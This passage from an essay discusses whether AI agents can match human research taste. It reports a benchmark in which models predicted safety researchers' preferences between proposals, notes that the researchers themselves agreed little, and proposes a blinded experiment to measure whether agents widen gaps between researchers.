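Agents may also acquire taste themselves. In the model, they replace each researcher whose taste is worse than theirs, and differences between people stop mattering once agents pass the best human. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how close AI models are to matching researchers' taste. Ten safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and AI models then predicted which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Other researchers would have been right about 77% of the time.

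The 77% figure applies only to 92 pairs chosen because one researcher had a strong, confident preference. Before this filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. If preferences follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' opinions. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which reached 68% only for judgements that people still felt strongly about afterwards.

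One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have differed little in quality. Even so, the result is a problem for employers who want to hire for research taste. If experienced researchers can't agree on which proposal is better, one researcher's rating of a candidate's ideas will mostly reflect that researcher's own preferences.

A better approach would be to judge what the ideas lead to. Twenty researchers of varying experience could each submit five questions for the same agents to investigate, and five comparable projects they had done without agents. Judges would rate all the results without knowing whose they were. If the researchers' averages differed more with agents than without, agents would be widening the gap. Five questions each would be enough to start with, since five papers give an estimate of a physicist's Q that correlates at 0.73 with the true value. At the $3,000 per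 question that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the agents would cost up to $300,000, plus computing power.
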